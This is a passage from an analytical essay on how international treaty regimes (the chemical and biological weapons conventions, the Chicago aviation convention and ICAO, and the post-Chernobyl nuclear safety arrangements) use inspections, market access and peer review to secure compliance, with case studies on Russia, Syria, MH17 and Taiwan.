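Western governments got one strong clue about the Soviet programme in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other members had no right to inspect the site. The size of the programme became clear only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected. FAS reports that it was ten times as large as American or British intelligence had estimated. A second senior scientist, Kanatjan Alibekov, defected in 1992 with more details, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. The public did not hear Pasechnik's story until 1994.

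In 1992 Russia promised the United States and Britain that it would end its biological weapons programme. The three countries exchanged some visits, but these stopped within a few years, and Western experts never entered the main military laboratories. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a book in which Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the situation since then "ambiguous and unsatisfactory". Russia may or may not have kept part of the programme. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*, which is highly critical of Moscow, President Putin has gone back to denying that the programme ever existed.

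The suspicion was mutual. Leitenberg and Zilinskas write that the Soviets believed the United States had never ended its own programme, and they think this belief partly motivated the Soviet effort. Inspections in the United States might have removed that excuse, but the Soviet government was so interested in the new genetic techniques that it might have gone ahead anyway. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that the rivals should not have reached an agreement in these conditions. They reached one because signing demanded little of either, and the Soviet Union never complied with it.

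From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required governments to declare certain laboratories, receive visits and accept investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose American biodefence work and companies' secrets. The Bush administration was also sceptical of arms treaties in general, and the drug industry had lobbied against intrusive visits. But a more sympathetic administration would have faced the same difficulty, because visits strict enough to catch more cheating would also have exposed more secrets.

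The convention had 189 members by November 2026 but still no inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). A working group is preparing recommendations on seven subjects, including verification, for a review conference in 2027. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that in August the delegates made progress on a system for reviewing scientific developments but, with five negotiating days left, remained divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology.

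### A ban with inspectors

Negotiators on chemical weapons had much the same argument as those on intermediate-range missiles. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections anywhere at short notice. After the Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, the United States began to worry about its own secret sites and asked for more protection. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997.

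Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention declares its chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and the civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch the destruction of the weapons and make routine visits to civilian plants. Any member may also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The government of that state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop the visit. But the government can keep inspectors outside the site for several days and then cover equipment or shut down computers that have nothing to do with the accusation. This "managed access" protects unrelated secrets, but it also lowers the chance that inspectors will find a violation.

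No OPCW member has ever demanded a challenge inspection. A visit that found nothing would embarrass the accuser, and a precise request could reveal the accuser's sources. The OPCW therefore mostly checks what governments have declared.

Members also may not send states outside the convention the chemicals closest to weapons, and since 2000 they have withheld a second group that has some civilian uses. American manufacturers, which stood to lose export sales if the United States stayed out, urged the Senate to approve the treaty in 1997. Vaynman and Volpe write that industry had also pressed for limits on inspections to protect its trade secrets. The OPCW now has 193 members. Egypt and North Korea have never signed and Israel has not ratified. All three have security reasons for staying out that probably outweigh the loss of chemical imports.

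OPCW (2023) confirmed on 7 July 2023 that members had destroyed all their declared chemical weapons stockpiles, more than 72,304 tonnes. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000, together more than nine-tenths of the total. Both rivals finished years late, Russia in 2017 and the United States last of all the members. Russia kept destroying its weapons in front of foreign inspectors after it annexed Crimea in 2014.

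### What the inspectors missed

In March 2018, less than six months after Russia announced that its chemical weapons stocks were gone, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter were poisoned in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed by Soviet chemists. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after handling the discarded perfume bottle that had held the poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. In 2020 a similar agent nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia denied responsibility for both attacks, and its ambassador to the OPCW called the accusations over Navalny totally unfounded, according to Estado de Minas' *Opaq pede mais transparência a Síria e Rússia* (2021).

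An assassin needs very little nerve agent, and inspectors checking depots would be unlikely to find it. The failure in Syria was more serious because it involved an army. Syria joined the convention in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But it kept some weapons, and its forces went on using sarin and chlorine. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* reports that OPCW investigators have identified who carried out seven chemical attacks there.

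Inspectors gained much better access only after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024. Syria had originally declared 26 sites, but the OPCW suspects there are about 100 more. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to the Associated Press's *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In August, 19 of the 26 questions the OPCW has raised about Syria's declaration since 2014 remained open.

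However, the inspectors did raise those questions early. Western intelligence underestimated the Soviet biological programme for most of its existence, whereas the OPCW refused for years to accept Syria's declaration as complete. This refusal gave other governments grounds to act. In November 2023, the convention's members urged all states to prevent transfers to Syria of chemicals and equipment that it could use for weapons (United Nations, *Security Council, in Briefing, Told 'Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies' Persist*).

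### Does inspection deserve the credit?

The superpowers may have given up chemical weapons because their generals no longer wanted them. Nuclear weapons were a stronger deterrent, and well-equipped troops could protect themselves against gas. If so, inspectors only observed the destruction of weapons that governments no longer needed. The US Congress ordered the destruction of the old American stockpile in 1985, eight years before the convention.

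But Congress linked that order to a new generation of chemical weapons. The United States began producing them in 1987 and gave them up in 1990 under an agreement with the Soviet Union. Iraq used gas on a large scale against Iran in the 1980s, and Assad later thought chemical weapons were worth the risk of air strikes. Chemical weapons still had some use, though less for the superpowers than for weaker states.

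Low military usefulness also does not explain why the chemical ban held better than the biological one. Vaynman and Volpe rate both weapons as having a narrow military role, and the Nixon administration saw little value in biological weapons. If low usefulness were enough to secure compliance, the two bans should have held about equally well. Soviet leaders evidently saw more promise in biological weapons because of the genetic techniques that Zilinskas describes. Part of the difference in compliance therefore reflects what Soviet leaders expected from each weapon, rather than how the treaties handled inspection.

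Timing also complicates the comparison, since the Soviet Union signed the biological weapons ban in the middle of the Cold War and negotiated much of the chemical weapons ban as the Cold War ended. Russia after 1992 offers a closer comparison, because the same governments admitted inspectors to chemical depots but kept foreigners out of three military biological laboratories. Other states know what happened to the 40,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, but not what happened in the laboratories. That knowledge came from inspection, however useful either weapon was. Inspection probably had less influence on the decision to disarm, because governments are most willing to allow inspection of weapons they have already stopped valuing.

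### The taboo after the breaches

The norm against using chemical weapons is older than the inspectorate. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war but did not provide for inspections, and Morrow found that states generally followed the chemical weapons treaties in the twentieth century. Use on a battlefield is hard to hide, so governments could detect it themselves.

No government has openly defended the recent attacks. Syria and Russia claimed that rebels had staged the Syrian ones, and Russia denies the poisonings. Both governments are disputing facts, which does less harm to a norm than claiming that it should not bind anyone. In November 2019 the members, including Russia, agreed to add Novichok agents to the convention's most restricted list, their first addition to that list.

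Members could also act against a rival's wishes because the OPCW does not require consensus. Russia used its Security Council veto in 2017 to end an investigation into chemical attacks in Syria. In 2018 the convention's members voted, over Russian objections, to let the OPCW itself name those responsible. In April 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights.

Russia has received a lighter penalty. In 2023 it received 65 votes for a seat on the OPCW's executive council, one fewer than it needed. It has failed every year since, most recently in November 2026, when it won 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to the state agency TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026). It is still a full member. In TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* (2026), Russia's envoy objects that a group of military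 allies now holds more than a third of the seats. Majority votes make penalties possible, but they also give the losing side a complaint about unfair procedure, which can turn into a challenge to the norm.

The war in Ukraine is testing the norm further. *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025) reports Ukraine's claim that Russian forces regularly use munitions containing toxic chemicals and that almost 3,000 Ukrainian soldiers have been affected. The OPCW has confirmed a toxic substance in samples from the front, according to UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*, but Ukraine is still asking it to name those responsible. Earlier samples contained CS, a tear gas that police may use but that the convention forbids as a weapon of war. The taboo has survived in that accused governments deny what they did and other states impose some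 penalties. But it has only weakly restrained a government with a powerful protector, and it has done even less to restrain small-scale use by a great power.

The inspectorate's more immediate problem now is that the United States has not paid its full contribution. By October 2026 Washington had paid only a fifth of it, and in November the inspectorate was short a quarter of its $91 million annual budget, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The OPCW's director-general said it would pause operational work in December, including deployments to Syria.

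## Market access: civil aviation

Civil aviation also has inspectors, but it depends less on them than chemical disarmament does. An airline can earn money abroad only if foreign governments let its aircraft land, and those governments need a reason to trust another state's safety certification. The Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed in Chicago in December 1944, gives them that reason by setting common standards. If a state falls below those standards, its airlines can lose foreign routes without any vote to punish the state.

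### Sovereignty and common standards

The Chicago Convention begins by giving every state complete control of the airspace above its territory. A scheduled airline therefore needs permission from each country it serves, which governments usually grant in bilateral agreements. At the Chicago conference, the United States wanted largely open competition and Britain wanted an international body to regulate routes. They failed to agree, so the convention deals mainly with safety and navigation, where national interests conflict much less.

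The convention also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 members. Its elected Council sets technical standards on subjects such as pilots' licences and accident investigation. The Council adopts them by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of all ICAO members object, so no state has a veto.

A state that cannot or will not meet a standard may keep its own rule if it notifies ICAO of the difference. A reluctant state therefore has less reason to obstruct a strict standard. The main exception to this right is over the high seas, where every aircraft must follow the same rules of the air.

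However, filing a difference can limit where a state's aircraft may fly. ICAO members are only obliged to accept each other's certificates for aircraft and crews if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. Aircraft certified to a lower standard can still fly at home, but other governments may refuse them entry.

For decades ICAO could do little to check whether governments met the standards they claimed to meet. In 1992 the United States began assessing foreign regulators itself and restricting airlines from countries that failed. ICAO introduced compulsory audits of all its members in 1999, and the European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. Enforcement therefore depends a good deal on two large markets that most airlines want to enter. It is weaker against a rival whose airlines those markets have already shut out.

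### The years without the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union accepted an invitation to the Chicago conference, then recalled its delegation while it was on the way. Its official reason was the presence of Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which it considered hostile. According to a history published by ICAO, the conference left one of the 21 seats on the interim Council empty in case the Soviet Union changed its mind.

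Few people believed the official reason for the Soviet withdrawal. Takada (2010), in *The Soviet Attitude in the Creation of the Postwar Aviation Order*, stresses that the Soviet Union had kept even its wartime allies out of its airspace. In August 1944 Soviet negotiators proposed that American airlines fly the route to Moscow only as far as Cairo, where Soviet aircraft would take over. Adolf Berle, the chief American negotiator, wondered whether the other states could agree only without the Soviet Union. British officials suspected the withdrawal was a signal about Poland, and Berle later thought the Soviet Union might not have been ready.

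Nicklin (2009), in *The Skies that Bind*, a history of aviation in communist Europe, adds that Soviet leaders feared the United States would dominate the new body, since it had the most aircraft and the greatest capacity to build more. He argues that, in hindsight, the Soviet Union would have given up very little sovereignty by joining. But Soviet leaders could not have known that in October 1944, when the United States was still pressing for open skies.

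Flights between East and West continued on a small scale while the Soviet Union was outside ICAO. Members could refer to ICAO standards in their bilateral agreements, many of which followed a model Britain and the United States had settled in Bermuda in 1946. Non-members had to spell out much more in each agreement, including radio frequencies and weather reports. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a route between them in 1966, they had to specify operating rules, the frequency of flights and the airline each country would use.

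American policy added to the separation. From about 1947 the United States tried to contain Soviet power partly by restricting exports, including aircraft and spare parts. It also controlled airspace over part of occupied Germany, which lay under some of the most direct routes between Eastern and Western Europe. Nicklin finds that these restrictions pushed Eastern European airlines towards Soviet suppliers. That tied the airlines more closely to Moscow and gave Soviet aircraft makers a growing market, the opposite of what containment was meant to achieve. Moscow also encouraged the separation.

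Some Soviet allies belonged to ICAO while the Soviet Union stayed out. Czechoslovakia and Poland were founding members and remained after communist governments took power. Romania joined in 1965, Bulgaria in 1967 and Hungary in 1969. By then the Soviet Union had airliners that could compete with Western ones and no longer saw ICAO as an American tool.

Concern about hijacking may have finally persuaded the Soviet Union to join ICAO. Nicklin cites a *New York Times* report from October 1970 that this concern had outweighed Moscow's main objection, the cost of replacing equipment to meet ICAO's standards. The best-known Soviet hijacking came too late to explain the decision. Two hijackers forced an Aeroflot airliner to Turkey on 15 October 1970, the day the Soviet Union deposited its instrument of adherence. The United Nations Treaty Series entry *Convention on International Civil Aviation*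 (1971) records the deposit date and the Soviet objections to three articles. One article contained an outdated reference to colonial territories, and the other two limited which states could join, which Moscow called discriminatory.

The Soviet Union joined on the existing terms despite these objections, much as Downs and colleagues recommend for a reluctant state. Late entry worked in aviation partly because the Soviet Union could not build a competing system while it waited. In 1965 the Soviet bloc signed an agreement on maintenance, fares and payments among its airlines, but it set no technical standards to rival ICAO's.

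The two sides also differed less in equipment than in politics. Nicklin reports that Soviet-bloc navigation and air traffic control systems were nearly identical to those of ICAO members, though often older, and that governments began adapting them to Western practice in the early 1970s. ICAO's standards had therefore influenced a non-member before it joined, probably because any airline that wanted to fly to Paris had to work with French controllers. Membership made flights simpler to arrange and gave Moscow a say in later standards.

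### The ban on shooting at airliners

Membership did much less to restrain the Soviet air force. In 1952, before Moscow joined the convention, Soviet fighters fired on a French airliner on its way to Berlin. The deadliest attack came on 1 September 1983, thirteen years after Moscow joined, when a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, killing all 269 people on board. The airliner had strayed far off course over Soviet territory on its way from Alaska to Seoul.

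Moscow first denied knowing what had happened, then admitted the attack and claimed the flight had been spying for the United States. ICAO's investigators found no evidence of spying. The Soviet Union had recovered the flight recorders but hid them, and Russia handed them over only after the Soviet collapse. The recordings supported the view that the crew had made a navigation error. Several Western governments briefly suspended flights by Aeroflot, the Soviet airline.

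On 10 May 1984 an extraordinary session of ICAO's Assembly unanimously adopted an amendment to the convention, Article 3 bis. In it, states "recognize" that they must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The word "recognize" suggests that the duty already existed. A state may still order an intruding aircraft to land, and it keeps its rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence.

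The amendment needed 102 ratifications and did not take effect until October 1998. The Soviet Union ratified it in 1990. The United States had still not ratified it when it took effect, although its government regarded the rule as binding on all states under customary law. The United States, Japan and the Soviet Union, which controlled air traffic in the North Pacific, moved faster and agreed in 1985 to set up direct communications between their control centres. This agreement may have done more than the amendment to prevent another such attack there.

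On 3 July 1988 an American warship fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf mistook Iran Air flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States expressed regret but said the crew had acted in self-defence. ICAO's Council deplored the incident without finding that the United States had broken the convention. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families but did not admit liability.

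| Flight | Year | Deaths | Country blamed | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Air Lines 007 | 1983 | 269 | Soviet Union | Denial, then a claim that the aircraft was spying |
| Iran Air 655 | 1988 | 290 | United States | Mistaken identity and self-defence |
| Malaysia Airlines 17 | 2014 | 298 | Russia | Denial, with blame placed on Ukraine |
| Ukraine International Airlines 752 | 2020 | 176 | Iran | Denial for three days, then an admission of error |
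| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 | 2024 | 38 | Russia | Evasion, then a partial admission in 2025 |

None of these governments claimed a right to attack an ordinary passenger flight. They disputed the facts or said they had made a mistake, without challenging the norm itself. But governments could have made the same excuses before Article 3 bis, and mistakes are hard for any norm to prevent. The article's effect would be easier to see in cases where a commander held fire, but governments seldom publish those.

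The penalties depended as much on relations between the states as on the number of deaths. No government closed its airports to American airlines over Iran Air 655, although several had closed theirs to Aeroflot five years earlier. This may be partly because Washington admitted its shootdown within hours, whereas Moscow took days.

### The ruling on flight MH17

A surface-to-air missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 (MH17) over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014. An investigation by Australia, Belgium, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Ukraine concluded that the missile launcher had come from a Russian army brigade. In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before the ICAO Council. The Council accepted jurisdiction, and Russia stopped taking part in 2024, complaining of bias, according to Kommersant's *МИД России*.

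On 12 May 2025 the ICAO Council voted that Russia had breached Article 3 bis. ICAO described this as the first time its Council had decided the merits of a dispute between members. On 30 June the Council issued its reasons and ordered the parties to negotiate reparations in good faith. The Brussels Times' *EU renews MH17 justice call as Russia contests reparations years later* reports that Australia and the Netherlands asked Russia in August to begin talks but received no reply. Russia instead appealed to the International Court of Justice on 18 September.

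Russia relies heavily on Article 89 of the convention, which preserves the "freedom of action" of states affected by war. It argues that the convention, including Article 3 bis, does not apply to what states do in armed conflict, so the Council had no jurisdiction. JURIST's *Russia files appeal against UN Aviation Council MH17 decision* lists further Russian objections to the Council's procedures, its standard of proof and the independence of the investigation.

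The Council had read Article 89 more narrowly. It accepted that military operations do not violate Article 3 bis if they comply with the law of armed conflict, but unlawful attacks on airliners would still fall under that article. Pezzano (2026), in *Can an aggressor invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, proposes a further limit, that a state that starts a war by aggression should not be able to use that war to escape its duties. He draws on a draft rule of the UN's International Law Commission that stops an aggressor from suspending a treaty for its own benefit. He concedes that the argument would be hard to apply to MH17, because no authoritative body has determined that Russia was committing aggression in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

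The Court's answer could matter well beyond this case. Surface-to-air missiles are most likely to hit airliners during a war or when one seems close. If the Court accepts Russia's reading, Article 3 bis will remain in force but stop applying in many of the situations where passengers need it most. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, Russia is disputing the norm's application, but its interpretation would remove much of the norm's content.

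Russia has also offered different accounts of who fired the missile, though both blame Ukraine. Its appeal suggested that separatists had captured the missile system from Ukraine's army. In July 2026, according to TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*, its Foreign Ministry said there was evidence that Ukrainian forces themselves had shot the aircraft down.

Russia's complaint about procedure has more substance. Council members represent governments and are not independent judges, and they announced their conclusion seven weeks before they issued their reasons. An appeal to a court is a reasonable safeguard against a political verdict, but it has not always helped the losing side. In 2020 the International Court of Justice dismissed appeals by Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in a dispute over their restrictions on Qatari flights. *Appeal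 Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council* describes this as only the second time the Court had heard an appeal from the Council.

Russia filed its main written argument on 29 June 2026. Its Foreign Ministry said on 5 November that the case had reached the merits and that the Council's decision was frozen, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). Under the convention, an appeal suspends such a decision until the Court rules, so Russia does not have to negotiate reparations in the meantime.

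The Court may also consider an appeal from Iran over the Ukrainian airliner that Iranian forces shot down in 2020. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took the case to ICAO, whose Council rejected Iran's preliminary objection in March 2025. Iran appealed a month later (International Court of Justice, *Iran files an application against Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom*, 2025). Two governments accused of similar attacks have thus chosen to argue within the convention's procedures, though both can gain time by doing so.

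### Leased aircraft and lost elections

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also led it to break one of the convention's most basic technical rules. Much of the Russian fleet consisted of Boeing and Airbus aircraft owned by foreign leasing companies and registered abroad, chiefly in Bermuda and Ireland. Western sanctions required many of the companies to end their leases. Bermuda could no longer check the Russian-operated aircraft on its register, so it suspended their airworthiness certificates.

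On 14 March 2022 Russia passed a law that let its airlines put foreign-owned leased aircraft on the Russian register and keep flying them. Russian airlines still held more than 400 of these aircraft, worth about $10 billion. The owners had not agreed to the change, and many of the aircraft remained on their original registers. The Chicago Convention forbids double registration because one state must be responsible for an aircraft's safety. If two states claim that role, each may assume the other has done the checks, or dispute the other's right to do them.

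ICAO issued a formal warning about Russian safety oversight, and its Assembly condemned the breaches that autumn. The European Union banned 21 Russian airlines, and the United States lowered its rating of the Russian regulator. These two steps had little effect on Russia, because the EU and the United States had already closed their airspace to Russian aircraft. States that still wanted Russian flights had more influence. Russian media reported in May 2022 that China was refusing entry to re-registered aircraft, apparently because it doubted their papers. Friendly governments may have had their own commercial reasons for caution, such as lawsuits by leasing companies, but Russia still needed their airports.

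Russia later settled with some of the leasing companies and acquired their aircraft. The payments removed part of the legal problem and made the aircraft easier to use abroad. But the rule had failed to make Russia return the aircraft when doing so would have crippled its airlines. UNN's *Ukraine and its partners applied pressure* reports that in November 2026 Ukraine was still accusing Russia of flying aircraft without valid airworthiness certificates.

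ICAO's members also penalized Russia politically. Russia had held one of the Council seats reserved for "states of chief importance in air transport", but it is not on the list of winners in ICAO (2022). It tried again in September 2025 and won 87 of the 93 votes it needed. Ryan's *Russia ICAO Rejoin Bid Blocked* reports that the Assembly rejected a Russian request for another vote. The Council had also complained of interference with satellite navigation signals, which Moscow denies causing.

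In November 2026 members elected four more states to an enlarged Council. Russia did not stand. UNN attributes this to pressure from Ukraine, the United States and European governments, though Russia may have expected to lose again after two defeats. Indonesia, the winner with the fewest votes, received 110, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes*. Russia's Foreign Ministry said it hoped the enlarged Council would be more professional and cited the MH17 ruling as a political decision, according to RT's *Россия рассчитывает на повышение эффективности Совета ИКАО после расширения* (2026).

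Russia could have left the convention by giving a year's notice, but it stayed, sought a seat on the body that had ruled against it and took its complaint to court. It also keeps asking ICAO for help. Vesti.az's *Россия срочно обратилась в ICAO из-за угроз гражданской авиации* reports that in September 2026, when Ukraine warned that flying over Russia was dangerous and asked for a ban on civil flights there, Moscow urged ICAO to condemn the warnings as unlawful interference.

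These choices are stronger evidence that Russia values membership than that it accepts every norm. Its airlines still fly to China, Turkey and the Gulf, and leaving ICAO would make their certificates harder to defend. Litigation also costs far less than reparations. The European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible for MH17 in July 2025, but Russia had already left that court's system and refused to recognise the judgment. Russia responded to ICAO's ruling through legal channels because it still had membership benefits to lose.

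### Taiwan

The Republic of China, whose government moved to Taiwan in 1949, signed the Chicago Convention as a founding member. ICAO recognised the People's Republic as China's only representative in 1971, and Beijing took up its place in 1974. Taiwan has been outside ICAO ever since, although its controllers manage a busy region of airspace between Japan and South-East Asia. This is now the convention's most prominent exclusion, and it follows from Beijing's position. The Soviet Union, another communist power, had demanded in 1970 that the convention be open to every interested state.

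Taiwan is not a member of ICAO, but its regulator keeps its rules in line with ICAO's standards. It gets documents and notices through friendly governments, industry bodies and commercial publications, and exchanges operational messages directly with neighbouring control centres. The United States makes its own assessment of Taiwan's regulator and gives it the top safety rating, so Taiwanese airlines can fly there. These arrangements work well enough for routine flights, but Taiwanese officials complain that information can arrive late and that they have no part in drafting standards.

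Exclusion does more harm when the dispute is with Beijing. In January 2018 China opened a northbound route close to the middle of the Taiwan Strait without Taiwan's agreement. Taiwan called the route a safety risk but could not bring a case before ICAO's Council. It retaliated by refusing to approve extra holiday flights by two mainland airlines, which inconvenienced many of its own citizens. Beijing allowed Taiwan to attend ICAO's Assembly as a guest in 2013, when relations were better, but Taiwan received no invitation in 2016, after a party less friendly to Beijing had won its presidency. Taiwan's access depended on cross-strait politics and had little to do with how safe its aviation was.

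### Results on the five tests

Aviation's technical standards have attracted outsiders more clearly than any rule on exports or weapons. The Soviet bloc had adopted similar systems before 1970, and Taiwan follows the standards although it has no vote on them. But the standards are shallow by the measure of Downs and colleagues, because every airline benefits from common radio procedures and reliable maps. Their spread therefore gives only limited guidance on rules that require a government to give up something it wants.

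Whether governments will follow the rules against their own interests is less certain. They pay for inspectors and new equipment mostly because their airlines earn money from the routes this opens. Russia broke the registration rule once obeying it threatened most of its foreign-built fleet. The ban on attacking airliners carries a military risk, since a commander who waits to identify an aircraft may lose the chance to stop a real attack.

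Breaches still draw a response. The ruling against Russia and its lost elections show that ICAO can act against a great power, because no member has a veto. But the penalties came late, and the families of the MH17 victims are still waiting for reparations. In Government.nl's *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States* (2026), ministers from the five investigating countries again called for Russian cooperation.

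The convention and ICAO have both survived wars and changes in the balance of power. Russia and the West have kept their airspace closed to each other's aircraft since 2022, as the convention allows, but both still use the common standards on their remaining routes. This flexibility has helped the regime last, because two members can stop flights between them without either having to leave.

Market access supports some of the convention's rules more than others. An unsafe aircraft endangers the country it flies to, so that country has a direct reason to refuse it. A missile attack on an airliner over a distant war zone does not make the attacker's airliners less safe, and the convention does not require other states to refuse them. Governments can still ban them as a sanction, as they briefly did to Aeroflot in 1983, but they must choose to bear the cost.

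## Accident reports and peer review: nuclear safety

Countries can enforce safety standards on foreign aircraft by refusing to let them land, but they have no such power over a nuclear power station abroad. Until 1986 there were also few binding international standards for nuclear safety. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) explains that governments had long had binding rules for ships and aircraft, but regarded the safety of a power station as a matter for the country it stood in. The accident that year at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, undermined that view by spreading radioactive material over much of Europe.

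### The Soviet silence and the conventions of 1986

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. The Soviet authorities evacuated the neighbouring city of Pripyat the next day but did not tell other governments. Swedish instruments detected the fallout, and checks at the Forsmark power station showed that it came from elsewhere. Moscow did not answer Swedish inquiries. According to Ukrinform's *Chornobyl*, it acknowledged the accident in a 14-second television news item on 28 April, and only after Sweden threatened to go to the IAEA. UPI (1986) reported that Washington had apparently received no diplomatic notice, and that the Soviet Union had never before admitted to a nuclear accident. According to a timeline in The Spokesman-Review, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, first addressed the country about the accident on 14 May and accused the West of exaggerating.

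After the Chernobyl accident, Gorbachev called for an international regime for nuclear safety, and President Reagan supported a collective effort. Negotiators completed two conventions in four months. States adopted both on 26 September 1986, and the Early Notification Convention took effect a month later. The Assistance Convention, under which states cooperate in sending help after an accident, took effect in February 1987. Earlier efforts had achieved much less. IAEA members gave up on a draft assistance agreement in the 1960s, and the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in the United States led only to voluntary guidelines, which the 1986 negotiators could build on.

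The Early Notification Convention requires a state that has a nuclear accident to report what happened, where and when to the IAEA and to any country the accident may affect. The state must then supply details such as the likely cause, the make-up and height of the release, and the weather, so that neighbours can estimate where the radiation will go.

This duty applies only if radiation has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The text, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), sets no figure for that threshold, so the state that had the accident is the first to judge whether it was met, when it has most reason to play the accident down. The convention covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which seems wide enough to include a submarine's, but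 its list of facilities and activities does not mention nuclear weapons or weapon tests. Reporting accidents outside the list is voluntary, though the five recognised nuclear powers have said they will report accidents with weapons too.

Two later episodes in Russia suggest how much these gaps matter. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. The measurements pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses spent fuel, but Russia denied there had been an accident. The doses elsewhere in Europe were harmless, so even a frank government might have decided it had no duty to report. In August 2019 an explosion during weapons work on Russia's White Sea coast killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Russia released little information, and several of its stations in the test ban treaty's monitoring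 network stopped sending data.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, including four international organisations. Most of them give up very little by joining, because the duty to notify applies only after an accident.

### Operators inspect one another

The 1986 conventions dealt with accidents that had already happened. Reactor operators took on more of the work of preventing accidents through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which they founded in Moscow on 15 May 1989. According to WANO, operators had concluded that an event at one plant affected every plant. Italian operators, for example, had no part in the Chernobyl accident, but Italy closed all its nuclear power stations after a referendum in 1987.

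Governments could already invite IAEA experts to review a plant. But a government can also fine an operator or shut down its plant, which discourages staff from admitting mistakes, and during the Cold War an official inspection by a rival would have raised fears of spying. Engineers could compare maintenance routines without resolving those problems. World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* reports that many of the World Association of Nuclear Operators' programmes copied those of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American companies set up after Three Mile Island.

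WANO has regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, each with its own governing board, and a London office that sets common policies. An operator can change centres without leaving WANO, so Ukrainian and Russian operators can remain in the same association without working through the same office. Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* records that the Chernobyl plant belonged to the Moscow centre from 1989 and later moved permanently to Paris.

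In a peer review, a team of experienced staff from other operators first studies a plant's performance data and past incidents. The team then spends two or three weeks at the plant, watching control room crews and maintenance work, interviewing staff and comparing what it finds with WANO's standards. When the team finds a problem, it discusses it with the plant's staff, and at the end it presents its main findings to managers. The plant draws up a plan to correct the faults, and a smaller team returns, usually about two years later, to check progress.

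WANO keeps the reports confidential because staff speak more openly if regulators, courts and journalists are unlikely to read what they said, and because companies do not want to advertise their weaknesses. But outsiders then cannot tell whether a review was thorough or whether the plant acted on it.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) completed its 200th peer review in 2003, at the South Ukraine plant, according to its magazine (WANO, 2003). By the end of 2009 it had reviewed every commercial nuclear power station at least once. Its members now run more than 460 reactors.

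There is some evidence that this work changed practice at Soviet-designed reactors. In 1991 IAEA experts found the Kozloduy plant in Bulgaria in very poor condition, and WANO ran an emergency programme there with European money. But Soviet engineers made the most important changes to Chernobyl-type reactors themselves, including faster control rods. Peer review probably improved how staff ran Soviet-designed plants, but the European Union required Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia to close their oldest ones as a condition of membership.

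The worldwide rate of unplanned automatic shutdowns fell by more than half between 1990 and the mid-2000s. Better equipment and stricter regulators must account for some of the decline. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan exposed a serious omission in WANO's peer reviews, which concentrated on daily operation and largely ignored design, including protection against a tsunami. The plant's owner was a WANO member. WANO then widened the reviews to cover some aspects of design and held them every four years instead of every six.

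### National reports without penalties

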